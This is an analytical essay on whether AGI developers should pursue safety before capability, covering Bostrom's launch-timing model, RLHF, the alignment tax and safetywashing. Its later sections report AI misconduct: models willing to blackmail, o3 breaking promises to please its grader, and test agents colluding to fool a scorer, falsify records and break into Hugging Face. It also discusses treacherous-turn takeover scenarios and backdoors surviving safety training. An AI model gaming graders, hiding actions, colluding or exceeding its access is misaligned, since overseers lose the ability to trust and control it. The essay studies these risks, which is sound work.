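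But a safety-first project doesn't have to demand proof, since people often have good reason to think something is safe without it. Regulators approve aircraft based on testing, analysis and long experience with similar machines. Goertzel and Pitt list measures that could provide weaker assurance than proof, including stable top-level goals, ethical teaching suited to the AGI's stage of development, and slow self-improvement with heavy human involvement. A project that refused to go further until it had these in place would be safety-first. Goertzel and Pitt wanted AGIs that were "significantly more likely than not" to be friendly, while a more cautious developer might want 99 percent confidence or more, and the impossibility of proof doesn't settle how much assurance is enough.

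The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises either. One commenter on Wang's dialogue noted that if nobody can design a safe AI, that may be a reason not to fund safety research, but it isn't a reason to keep funding capability research. MIRI has moved in roughly this direction by calling for a halt.

Goertzel and MIRI disagree mainly about how dangerous it would be to build an AGI that hasn't been proven safe. Goertzel thought human values were fairly robust. He also thought a hard takeoff, in which an AI improves itself too fast for people to react, was very unlikely before some AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human. Someone who expects an AGI without a safety proof to kill everyone can accept all his reasons for thinking such a proof impossible and conclude that nobody should build an AGI.

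### Delay costs lives

Goertzel also complained that avoiding beneficial AGI because of speculative concerns amounted to "killing my grandma". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did a lot to spread concern about AI risk, works out a version of this argument in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

Bostrom argues from two premises, that about 170,000 people die every day and that a successful superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. Waiting gives researchers time to make superintelligence safer, but people keep dying in the meantime. He concludes that beyond some point, further delay takes more years of life from the people now alive than it saves them. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

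In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. If the launch succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old and stays there, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Let $x$ be the probability of failure. Launching now gives people more expected years than never launching if

$$(1-x)\cdot 1400 > 40,$$

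which holds for any $x$ below about 97 percent.

This figure is less alarming than it looks, because it leaves out the option of waiting. In the next model, the risk starts at $p_0$ and shrinks at a steady rate $r$ as safety research advances. The yearly risk of death is $m_0 = 1/40$ before launch and $m_1 = 1/1400$ afterwards. The best time to launch is then

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}.$$

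Suppose that the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, so that $r = -\ln 0.9 \approx 0.105$. Then

$$t^* \approx \frac{1}{0.105}\ln\frac{0.5\,(0.025+0.105)}{0.025-0.0007} \approx 9.4 \text{ years}.$$

By then the risk has fallen to about 19 percent, and about a fifth of the people alive at the start have died of other causes. Life expectancy, counted from the start, is about 910 years, compared with 700 for launching immediately. If people wait longer, the additional deaths from other causes outweigh the gain in safety.

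The 19 percent threshold depends on how fast safety improves. If the risk falls by just 1 percent a year, the threshold is 69 percent, so anyone who starts at 50 percent should launch at once. If the risk halves every year, the threshold is about 3 percent. A higher starting risk doesn't change the threshold, but it takes longer to reach it.

Many people also care less about the distant future than about the near future, which economists represent with a discount rate. At 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The highest risk worth taking, if the only alternative is never to launch, drops from 97 percent to about 44. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best waits for many combinations of assumptions, including these for a starting risk of 50 percent:

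| Yearly fall in risk | No discounting | 3% discount rate | 3% discount rate, and life twice as good after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | 29.1 years | Launch now |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |

Discounting matters most when safety research is slow, because when it is fast, everyone should wait a few years and then launch, almost regardless of how much they value the future.

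Bostrom thinks safety research will speed up once an AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use its abilities in their work. He calls this a "safety windfall", and expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, perhaps a year of fast progress, and then a slowdown. He therefore concludes that, under many assumptions, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

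This plan puts capability first until the AGI exists, then calls for restraint. It depends heavily on the windfall, which the model assumes and which is essentially Goertzel's point about needing something to study. The model also places all the risk of an AI catastrophe at launch. The incidents during testing in 2026 suggest that some of it would come earlier, while researchers were still studying the system.

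A more basic objection is that Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, as he acknowledges. Even among them, the old, sick and poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable. If future generations count too, the main question becomes whether humanity survives. The main danger in waiting is then that something else destroys civilisation first, and that risk is probably much lower than any one person's risk of dying. Bostrom cites his 2003 paper, which showed that very long delays can be worthwhile from this perspective if they make extinction less likely.

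As a rough illustration, suppose the risk of extinction from other causes is 0.1 percent a year, and zero after a successful launch. Replacing the death rates in his formula with these numbers lengthens the wait in the worked example from 9 years to about 38 and lowers the risk at launch from 19 percent to below 1 percent. Any figure far below the ordinary death rate would have a similar effect, so the case for hurrying depends heavily on leaving future people out of the calculation.

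The case for building capability first also depends on medicine making little progress without AGI. Bostrom says that if people became confident of cutting age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching AGI, because most people alive now could expect to live that long.

He doesn't think the model by itself supports any particular policy. He lists many ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit later pauses, drive the work to less scrupulous developers, or let faster hardware accumulate and cause a more explosive advance afterwards. These are reasons to be careful about how and when to pause, and several apply much less to a single project that slows down.

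### A careful developer should be at the frontier

Even if somebody should build AGI soon, a safety-minded project could leave it to others. The argument that it shouldn't goes like this:

- Some of the most serious safety problems appear only in the most capable models.
- The people who build those models are best placed to study them, and have the most influence on how other developers and governments behave.
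- If careful developers stay out, less careful ones will build the models anyway.
- So a careful developer should build frontier models itself.

Anthropic said in a 2023 statement of its core views on AI safety that it needed to do safety research on frontier systems, and that some of the worst problems might arise only in systems near human level. OpenAI states in its charter that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to be effective, because policy and safety advocacy alone wouldn't be enough.

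Some safety problems do seem to arise as models become more capable. One is their growing ability to solve problems without writing out the reasoning, which researchers could hardly have measured in models that lacked it. Developers can also monitor a model while they train it. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Claude 4 was the first model family that Anthropic assessed for alignment during training, and several faults surfaced, including a willingness to blackmail.

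Still, researchers can do a lot of this work if they have access to strong models, even if they don't own the strongest one. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 without having built it. The original blackmail tests covered models from across the industry. Kutasov's team did most of its experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which were no longer Anthropic's newest models when the team published its results. Outsiders would have needed Anthropic's help to retrain those models, but they wouldn't have needed to build a rival model.

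The evidence about influence is weaker. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the blackmail exercise was to have something "visceral" to describe to policymakers. So Anthropic's researchers do try to use their position to influence policymakers, but we can't tell from this remark whether any policymaker acted differently as a result.

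Critics object that this reasoning would justify almost any race, because any developer that believes it is more responsible than its rivals can use it, and most developers probably believe that. If two laboratories each consider the other reckless, each speeds up to stay ahead, and both end up with less time for safety than if neither had. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which draws on interviews with people in the field, lists support for the leading AGI companies, and the resulting race dynamics, among the mistakes that interviewees mentioned most often. The interviews show that this criticism is common among people who know the field, but not that it is correct, since the interviewees didn't agree on what the mistakes were.

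The argument works better for some dangers than for others. It matters a lot who builds AGI first if the main worry is that a dictator or a criminal will control it. But if the main worry is that nobody knows how to align AGI, a careful developer that wins by rushing may build the system that goes wrong.

A careful developer benefits most from being at the frontier if it is willing to give up its lead. Bostrom describes a frontrunner that uses some or all of its lead to take extra precautions once AGI becomes possible. He finds this pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he also says it is unclear who is ahead now, and that any lead is a few months. A developer that races for years to get three months ahead can use that lead for at most three extra months of safety work, unless its competitors agree to stop as well.

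## What is the case for solving safety first?

Building first makes sense if a project can learn from its early systems and fix whatever goes wrong with them. Yudkowsky's case for solving safety first is that developers may not get this chance with the system that matters most. He worked the case out over more than a decade, and MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) gives a compact version. The core of it is:

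1. An AI can be highly intelligent and have almost any goals.
2. Human values are complicated, and an AI whose goals are only nearly right could ruin almost everything people care about.
3. Once AI systems can improve themselves, they may go far beyond human ability very quickly.
4. If an AI at that level has the wrong goals, nobody will be able to correct them.

If all this is true, developers need to know how to give an AI the right goals before they build one that can take off. Wrong goals lead to harm because almost any goal is easier to reach with more matter and energy. MIRI's example is an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would have a reason to take the resources people depend on, even if it had no hostility toward them.

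### Can an AI have any goals at all?

In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky argues that almost any logically consistent property belongs to at least one possible mind. A brilliant paperclip maximiser is therefore possible, but that doesn't mean engineers will build one. When MinibearRex (2012) reopened the essay for discussion on LessWrong, one reader asked about the much smaller set of AIs that people could invent in the near future. If most of those turned out friendly, the huge number of hostile minds that nobody builds would hardly matter.

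This objection has become stronger since 2012. Developers now train AI models on human writing, and the models pick up human concepts and habits from it, so they are nothing like a random draw from all possible minds.

The reply is that something still has to give an AI good motives. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn as the brain does, cites high-functioning sociopaths as proof that people can be competent without caring about others. He also imagines giving MuZero, a program that learns games by trial and error, a reward of zero whatever it does. He argues that it would act at random forever and never start trying to improve the lives of the ghosts in Pac-Man. This is enough for Yudkowsky's argument, which requires only that ordinary training could produce the wrong goals, not that most buildable AIs would be hostile.

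### Goals that are nearly right

MIRI claims that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that even the shortest computer program that fully described them would be long. It also claims they are fragile. Dialling nine of the ten digits of a phone number correctly doesn't connect you to someone 90 percent similar to the person you wanted. Similarly, aliens who shared nearly all human values but hardly ever got bored might spend most of their computing power replaying one perfect experience with tiny variations.

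Yudkowsky's 2004 essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives examples closer to engineering. An AI trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. An AI built around a reward button, which users press when the AI pleases them, might fill the solar system with ever larger records of its own reward.

Loosemore replies in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* that the AIs in such stories are too incoherent to take seriously. An AI clever enough to take over the world would know that its makers never wanted this. Loosemore expects it to notice the flaw in its design and change itself, probably becoming safer.

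The usual answer is that an AI can understand what people want without wanting it too. An AI that cares only about smiles can know exactly what its makers intended and still see no flaw to fix. Its makers also can't ask it for help beforehand, because they have to write the code it starts from.

In 2001, Yudkowsky had already separated these problems into three: getting an AI to make the right decision in a given case, making it able to learn what is right, and making it *want* to learn. He thought only the third was unique to friendly AI. Today's chatbots have weakened the case for worrying about the first two. They can explain why tiny smiley faces would be a terrible result, without a programmer having had to define happiness for them. But their explanations don't show which goals guide them when they act.

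The phone number comparison is also questionable because, unlike neighbouring phone numbers, neighbouring sets of values might have a lot in common. People with quite different values live together well enough, though partly because none of them controls everything. A small error in an AI's goals is most dangerous when the AI has enough power to impose them on everybody.

### How fast could it happen?

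In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues trace the idea of a runaway takeoff to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines smart enough to improve themselves would keep finding further improvements and leave human intelligence far behind. Yudkowsky adds that AI progress has no particular reason to stop at the human level. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he expects a well-designed mind to do more than a human can with less data and computation.

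His 2001 design for friendly AI assumed a takeoff of weeks or hours, partly as a safety margin. He compared this to planning a toll bridge, where a cautious financial forecast assumes half the expected traffic but a cautious engineer assumes ten times as much, mostly heavy trucks. An AI that stays friendly through a sudden takeoff should also stay friendly through a slow one. But he also thought an extremely fast takeoff was the most likely outcome.

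The economist Robin Hanson disagreed, and in 2008 he and Yudkowsky debated the subject at length. In a comment on *What I Think, If Not Why*, one scenario is a two-year takeoff in which people who noticed the AI after one year might have another year to destroy it. A reply addressed to Hanson is that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but hardly unheard-of. By 2013, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky was treating the returns an AI would get from investing in its own intelligence as a set of open questions.

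Frontier models since then have not looked much like the efficient mind he described, since they need enormous data centres and far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. This makes it less plausible that a modest program could become superintelligent overnight, but a takeoff could still be too fast for people to cope with. In Gan's model, it takes about 18 months. Byrnes complains that people treat "infinitely fast" and "harmless" as the only two options.

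### Mistakes that nobody can correct

The 2001 design also assumed that developers had to build the first version without any errors they couldn't recover from. The obvious objection is that they can test the AI beforehand and switch it off if something goes wrong.

On October 27, 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met Karnofsky, Amodei and the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt to discuss MIRI's strategy (MIRI, 2014). Steinhardt asked whether statistical tests could ever show that an AI would behave well. Yudkowsky distrusted such tests. He said that if you draw 1,000 times from a barrel and nothing goes wrong, you can be fairly confident about the next draw from the same barrel, but an AI that has become superintelligent has options it never had in the tests, so its next action comes from a different barrel. An AI that rewrites its own code could also permanently damage its goals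 with a single bad change.

Dileep George, a researcher in AI and neuroscience who joined DeepMind in 2022, expects AGI to develop gradually, with people noticing problems and adapting as they arise. Byrnes replies with what he calls the King Lear problem. People who plan a coup usually behave loyally until they expect to win, rather than starting with a feeble attempt and working up to a serious one. A competent AI with the wrong goals would have the same reason to cooperate, so the danger could grow for years without the visible problems getting any worse.

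Byrnes also doesn't think an AI would need to overpower everyone at once. Stalin couldn't have overpowered everyone else in the Soviet Union by himself, but he won allies and became very hard to remove. An AI could take decades to build its position and still end up beyond anyone's control.

Some of Yudkowsky's conclusions require a hard takeoff. Developers need a complete solution in advance only if an AI can go from harmless to unstoppable before they can react. His expectation that a single project would decide the outcome also depends on a hard takeoff. In a takeoff lasting several years, developers could find and fix some faults, and governments and rival developers would have time to respond.

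His other conclusions hold even if takeoff is slow. An AI could be capable without having good motives, it would have reasons to gather resources, and it might behave well in tests but not once it had real power. Someone who accepts these conclusions but expects a slow takeoff has good reason to keep safety ahead of capability, as a tandem project tries to do, but much less reason to demand a finished safety solution before building anything.

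### Can a project add safety later?

At the same meeting, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky gave another reason for starting with safety, which doesn't depend on the speed of takeoff. They argued that a system built to be safe has a different architecture from one built by the quickest route. Muehlhauser compared AGI to autopilot software. An engineer who only wants to solve a problem with little effort can use whatever works, but an autopilot needs guarantees about what it will and won't do, and engineers choose its whole structure to make those guarantees possible.

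In the transcript that MIRI published, Yudkowsky applies this to AGI. If the designers begin with a safe overall structure, they can leave many of the parts unconstrained. Suppose one part searches for mathematical proofs and another checks them. It doesn't matter how the search works, as long as the checker is sound and the searcher can't break out and attack the rest of the system. Parts that choose actions or change the AI's own code need much more care. He is much more pessimistic about adding safety afterward. Developers might salvage some pieces from a large, thrown-together AI, but they probably couldn't fit a safe structure over the whole thing.

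Steinhardt thought this was a matter of degree, and that the more technical safety research people do, the later in development they can add safety. Building it in from the start takes the least research but much more outreach, presumably because someone would have to persuade AGI builders to work that way.

Amodei imagined Google selling a neural network vision system that could fly a plane or guide a robot, although nobody understood in detail how it recognised things. He doubted that an AI containing such a system would necessarily be dangerous. Yudkowsky was mostly comfortable with that example because the system would only describe the world and leave decisions to something else. He was more worried about methods that produce actions directly, especially if those actions included changes to the AI itself.

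Amodei's question turned out to be the important one. Engineers can read an autopilot's code and test each part against a written requirement. A large language model has no separate part that makes the decisions. The same network interprets a request, plans a response and chooses what to do, using billions of numbers learned in training rather than written by engineers, so Yudkowsky's proposal to be relaxed about perception and strict about decisions is hard to apply to it.

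This partly supports MIRI's argument, because developers did take the quick route and can't give the kind of guarantee an autopilot needs. But they have also added a good deal of safety afterwards. Kutasov's team nearly eliminated blackmail in its tests by training an existing model further, without redesigning the network. Developers can also put ordinary software around a model to limit what it can access and monitor what it does, much as an aircraft has backup systems.

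So the comparison holds for guarantees but not for behaviour. A project can do much of the safety work late if it wants a model to behave well most of the time. But if it wants near-certainty, as Yudkowsky did, there is no known way to get that from a finished neural network. Starting earlier probably wouldn't have helped, since nobody knows how to design a network with such guarantees either.

### Work that more people can't speed up

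Even someone who thinks a project can add safety late might want the research to start early. MIRI argued in 2013 that some of the problems were so basic that nobody could describe a solution even for a computer with infinite power. Basic research often takes a long time, and its steps tend to depend on each other, since researchers have to state a problem before they can invent a method to solve it and then test that method.

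A simple formula shows why this matters. Suppose that safety research includes $S$ years of steps that must follow one another, and $P$ person-years of work that people can share out. With $n$ researchers, it takes

$$T = S + \frac{P}{n}$$

years. If $S$ is 8 and $P$ is 120, ten researchers need 20 years. Sixty need 10 years, and 600 need 8.2. If AGI arrives five years after the work begins, no amount of hiring will be enough. A project that spends its first years on capability and then recruits a large safety team has used up time that the team can't recover.

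Byrnes uses similar reasoning against George's research programme. Both men doubt that large language models are the right kind of algorithm for powerful AGI, and both think the key may be the learning method of the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. George wants to find out exactly how that method works, but Byrnes wants someone to find out how to give such an AGI good motives before that happens.

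He thinks the order matters because these are largely separate problems. Hunger, curiosity, the desire for friendship and other innate drives come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem, which lie below the cortex. In his introductory series on the safety of brain-like AGI, he argues that researchers already know enough about the brain to work on the AGI equivalent of these drives, and he expects further study of the cortex to add almost nothing to that work. If he is right, George could make great progress on capability while learning hardly anything about safety.

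Trial and error might not help enough either. Some approaches to the problem seem to need AI that stays reliable on strange inputs chosen to fool it, which machine-learning researchers have long failed to achieve. Others might require a full map of the connections in a human brain, which Byrnes thinks is decades away. And nobody knows how to tell whether some of the other approaches have worked.

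He also expects little warning. Hardly anybody will pay attention to a new kind of algorithm while it performs worse than language models. Once it performs better, companies can quickly run it on the chips and software they already have. He guesses that the time between the world noticing and the danger becoming serious could be a couple of years, or even zero.

An early start may not help this much. If the first necessary step is to observe a real AGI, as Goertzel thought, years of theory beforehand don't shorten the sequence. Researchers can also prepare for the wrong kind of system, as MIRI did. And although hiring more people can't shorten the sequential steps, AI systems may be able to by thinking faster than people. They can't speed up steps that depend on slow measurements, such as mapping a brain.

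Byrnes's reply to George explicitly sets aside language models, so it is a weaker criticism of today's largest companies, which do learn about safety from the models they build. He has in mind small projects with new brain-like designs, which have less reason to expect safety knowledge to come on its own.

### What capable models have started doing

Yudkowsky's smiley faces were hypothetical, but researchers can now look for the same problem in real systems. Developers train many models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Developers hope the model will learn to do the task as they intended, but it might learn to get high scores instead. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

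Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and at OpenAI. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different large set of invented documents, including memos and news articles. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

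Both copies then faced a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. They could complete the task only by breaking the promise. The researchers ran this experiment on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, both taken from one long run of reinforcement learning without safety training. The table shows how often the models broke the promise.

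| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Late in the run, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. A second test, in which a model had to decide whether to falsify a report, showed a similar pattern. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Again, later versions sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leaders. When the documents set users against leaders and left out the grader, the results changed relatively little, so the later versions hadn't simply become easier to influence.

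This result comes from one training run of one model family, and most of the tasks were short. The effect on programming style was strong in some tests and unclear in others. Training on the documents might also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend. Still, the result poses a difficulty for anyone who plans to build a model and then judge its safety by its behaviour. A model that is honest because it thinks honesty earns a good score may pass every test, and more training may only teach it what the testers want.

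A much more serious case occurred the same month, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, an outside platform where developers share AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI investigating it for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Cotra writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate, and that about 700 worked together on the attack. Most were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some gave up their own chance of success to help the group, and some tried to falsify the records of what they had done.

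Cotra had expected something much smaller. She describes the incident as more than halfway to a full AI takeover, and as perhaps the last clear warning, because later agents could hide their actions better. This is one investigator's judgement, and nobody can measure the distance to a takeover. A reader asked why OpenAI hadn't run the tests on machines with no internet connection. Better isolation might well have prevented the break-in, but it wouldn't have changed what the agents were trying to do.

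A capability-first advocate can accept all of this and point out that people discovered it by building AI systems. Nobody could have measured how o3 changed during training without training it, and nobody predicted a message board where hundreds of agents planned how to cheat. Theory did anticipate the general problem, since Yudkowsky's reward button from 2004 is recognisably the same one. But he couldn't have said when it would appear, how strong it would be, or which kinds of training would make it worse.

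Discovering a problem doesn't solve it. Højmark and colleagues offer a way to measure reward-seeking and explain why standard training might fail to remove it. They also studied o3 when OpenAI already had stronger models. Their work supports having models to study, but it gives little reason to build the next model before anyone understands the last one.

### If one project waits

The safety-first strategy has a serious practical problem, which Yudkowsky saw in 2001. If a careful project waits, it leaves AGI to projects that don't. He rejected proposals to give up AI because they relied on a "we" that didn't exist. If humanity could agree never to build AI, he argued, it could more easily agree to end world hunger. A ban would leave AI development to countries or groups that ignored it. Meanwhile, computers would keep getting faster, making AI easier to build but no easier to make friendly.

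His answer was for a careful project to get there first. Such a project would be less likely to win if safety made the work take much longer, but he thought that making an AI friendly would take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the work. By 2013, MIRI was less hopeful. It still wanted a friendly AI project to beat its rivals, but it expected careless projects to have a large advantage unless somebody deliberately boosted the careful one.

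MIRI now argues that everyone should stop. This fits the original premises better than one project's restraint does. If a single badly designed AGI could end humanity, one laboratory's decision not to build it offers little protection when another laboratory goes ahead. A project that waits alone does some good if it was the leader or if rivals follow its example. Otherwise, it mostly gives up its own influence. Waiting would offer real protection only if a common rule bound every competing developer.

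But this needs the same "we" that Yudkowsky once said didn't exist. Byrnes also asks who "we" is, and notes how hard it is to get everyone on Earth to agree to anything. His own proposal is for individual researchers like George to work on motives before the learning algorithm, which they can do without a treaty or a regulator. This would help most if few people were close to discovering that algorithm, and very little if many others were about to find it anyway.

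Warning people about AI also has a drawback, because a project that stops building can still help to create its competitors. A commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* distinguishes Yudkowsky's attempt to build a friendly AI from his efforts to publicise the danger, which also made people aware of how important AI could become. The commenter mentions an account in which Shane Legg first heard of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, ten years before Legg co-founded DeepMind.

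## Can safety work and capability work be kept apart?

To put capability or safety first, a project has to be able to tell the two kinds of work apart, but some work is both. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers worried about alignment developed it for language models, and it then became a standard step in making commercial chatbots.

### How RLHF works

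A language model fresh from its initial training only continues text. When researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-3 in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more story assignments. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that does what people ask:

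1. Contractors wrote good answers to a set of requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This set had about 13,000 requests.
2. The model produced several answers to each of about 33,000 requests, and contractors ranked them. The researchers used the rankings to train a separate "reward model" to predict which answers people would prefer.
3. The main model answered about 31,000 requests, the reward model scored its answers, and training strengthened whatever scored well.

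If two answers to the same request have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the reward model's predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88 percent.

The method appealed to people who worried about specifying goals because nobody has to write down what makes an answer good. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI from 2017, also wanted it as groundwork for harder methods, in which AI systems would help people judge work they couldn't evaluate alone. He thought researchers would struggle to develop those methods before they had a simple version working.

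The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time. InstructGPT also made things up about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where it had to use only the information in a supplied text. The reinforcement learning took less than 2 percent of the compute that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

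That comparison is out of date because developers now give their large models this kind of training too. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), modern systems often learn from millions of example answers, some of them synthetic. Developers have also added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which improves reasoning.

It's hard to say whether InstructGPT was a safety advance or a capability advance. The small InstructGPT model surely knew less than the large GPT-3, but it was more useful because it tried to answer the user's request. InstructGPT was also more truthful than GPT-3, but its output was much more toxic when users asked for toxic text. *Position*, a paper on the competing meanings of "AI alignment", argues that work can advance alignment in one sense and set it back in another. InstructGPT is a good example, since obeying the user and protecting everyone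 else are different goals.

### What RLHF did for sales

Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, wrote in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to untuned models of similar size. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

People disagree about how much of this success came from RLHF. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one reader attributes most of it to RLHF and values ChatGPT's effect at roughly $10 billion of extra investment in capability research. Christiano replies that training on good example conversations would have worked about as well. He thinks ChatGPT attracted attention mainly because it was easy to use and people hadn't noticed how good the underlying models had become.

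The reader later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, as an example of what happens without RLHF. The reader considered Sydney too aggressive to be commercially viable. But this evidence is weak because it relies on another forum member's guess about how Microsoft trained Sydney.

Their views moved closer once they used numbers. The reader guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano estimated that this increase might bring AGI forward by a week or two. The reader expected a larger effect, because much of the money would go directly into building AGI and because ChatGPT might have intensified the race. Even on Christiano's estimate, an alignment technique sped up capability a little.

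### The alignment tax

Safety work can also make a system less capable or slower to build. EA Forum's *alignment tax* defines the term in its title as the extra cost of making an AI aligned, compared with leaving it unaligned. Leike divides this cost into three parts:

- **Performance:** the aligned model does worse at some task. If it has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match the original model, it needs twice the compute, a tax of 100 percent.
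- **Development:** alignment takes staff, compute and paid feedback. Leike roughly guesses that InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 percent as much to develop as GPT-3, well above its share of training compute.
- **Time:** customers have to wait. The work took about nine months for GPT-3, and Leike thought OpenAI could later do it in three.

Researchers mostly measure the alignment tax as lost performance, and they have found positive, negative and near-zero taxes. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on several tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing some pretraining into the RLHF. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that RLHF made small models much worse on a range of language tests but improved the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters.

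The tax reappeared in reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took a model that other researchers had trained to reason at length and trained it further on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. They tried both immediate refusals and refusals that followed a long chain of reasoning.

| Model | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
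| Before reasoning training | 41% | 17% |
| After reasoning training | 63% | 60% |
| After reasoning training and immediate refusals | 32% | 1% |
| After reasoning training and reasoned refusals | 56% | 31% |

Training on immediate refusals made the model almost harmless but erased all its gains from reasoning training. Training on reasoned refusals lowered accuracy by only 7 points but left many harmful answers. In another model, training on reasoned refusals lowered the score on one reasoning test by 8 points and didn't reduce harmful answers.

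These results come from crude methods used on models with 32 billion parameters. The immediate refusals all came with the same short piece of reasoning, so it isn't surprising that the model got worse at thinking problems through. Huang and colleagues also defined harm broadly, and one of the questions they treated as harmful asks for the f-word in Spanish.

Later work suggests that much of the tax comes from the training method. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) attributes part of it to making a model imitate whole answers it didn't write, which disturbs its general reasoning as well as its decisions about safety. Correcting the model's own answers at the points that matter for safety gives a better trade-off. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic text about AI to a model's initial training data has only a marginal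 effect on general capability.

Reviews of this research disagree about whether the tax is avoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as an inevitable loss and finds that a slight loss remains even after mitigation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the evidence doesn't justify assuming the loss is unavoidable. The 2026 conclusion fits the results better, since some models improved.

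A project also needs to know whether safety will get more expensive as its models grow. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, writes the effort needed to bring a risk $r$ down to a fixed level in a model of size $N$ as

$$B_r(N) = a_r N^{\alpha_r}.$$

With an exponent $\alpha_r$ of 0.5, a model 100 times larger needs 10 times the effort, so safety takes a shrinking share of a budget that grows with the model. With an exponent above 1, it takes a growing share. In open models of up to 72 billion parameters, Canale measured an exponent of about zero for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky dispositions that the models expressed. The exponent for sycophancy was between 0.8 and 0.9, but the estimate was too uncertain to show whether the true value is above or below 1. A planted "backdoor", which makes a model misbehave when it sees a hidden trigger, survived general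 safety training at four of the five model sizes. Canale makes no claim about frontier models, and the exponents for false answers and dispositions rose towards 1 among the largest models tested.

### Safetywashing

Another way to measure the overlap between safety and capability work is to check whether more capable models also score better on safety benchmarks. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) did this for dozens of models. It used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to combine each model's results on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into one capability score, which captured about 71 percent of the variation among the chat models. It then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation between two rankings ranges from 100 percent, when they are identical, to −100 percent, when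 one is the reverse of the other.

| What the model gets a higher safety score for | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long passages, a test used in research on supervising advanced AI | 89% |
| Recognising everyday ethical considerations | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving conversational answers that people would like | 79% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33% |
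| Resisting human-written "jailbreaks", prompts meant to get around its safeguards | −31% |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |
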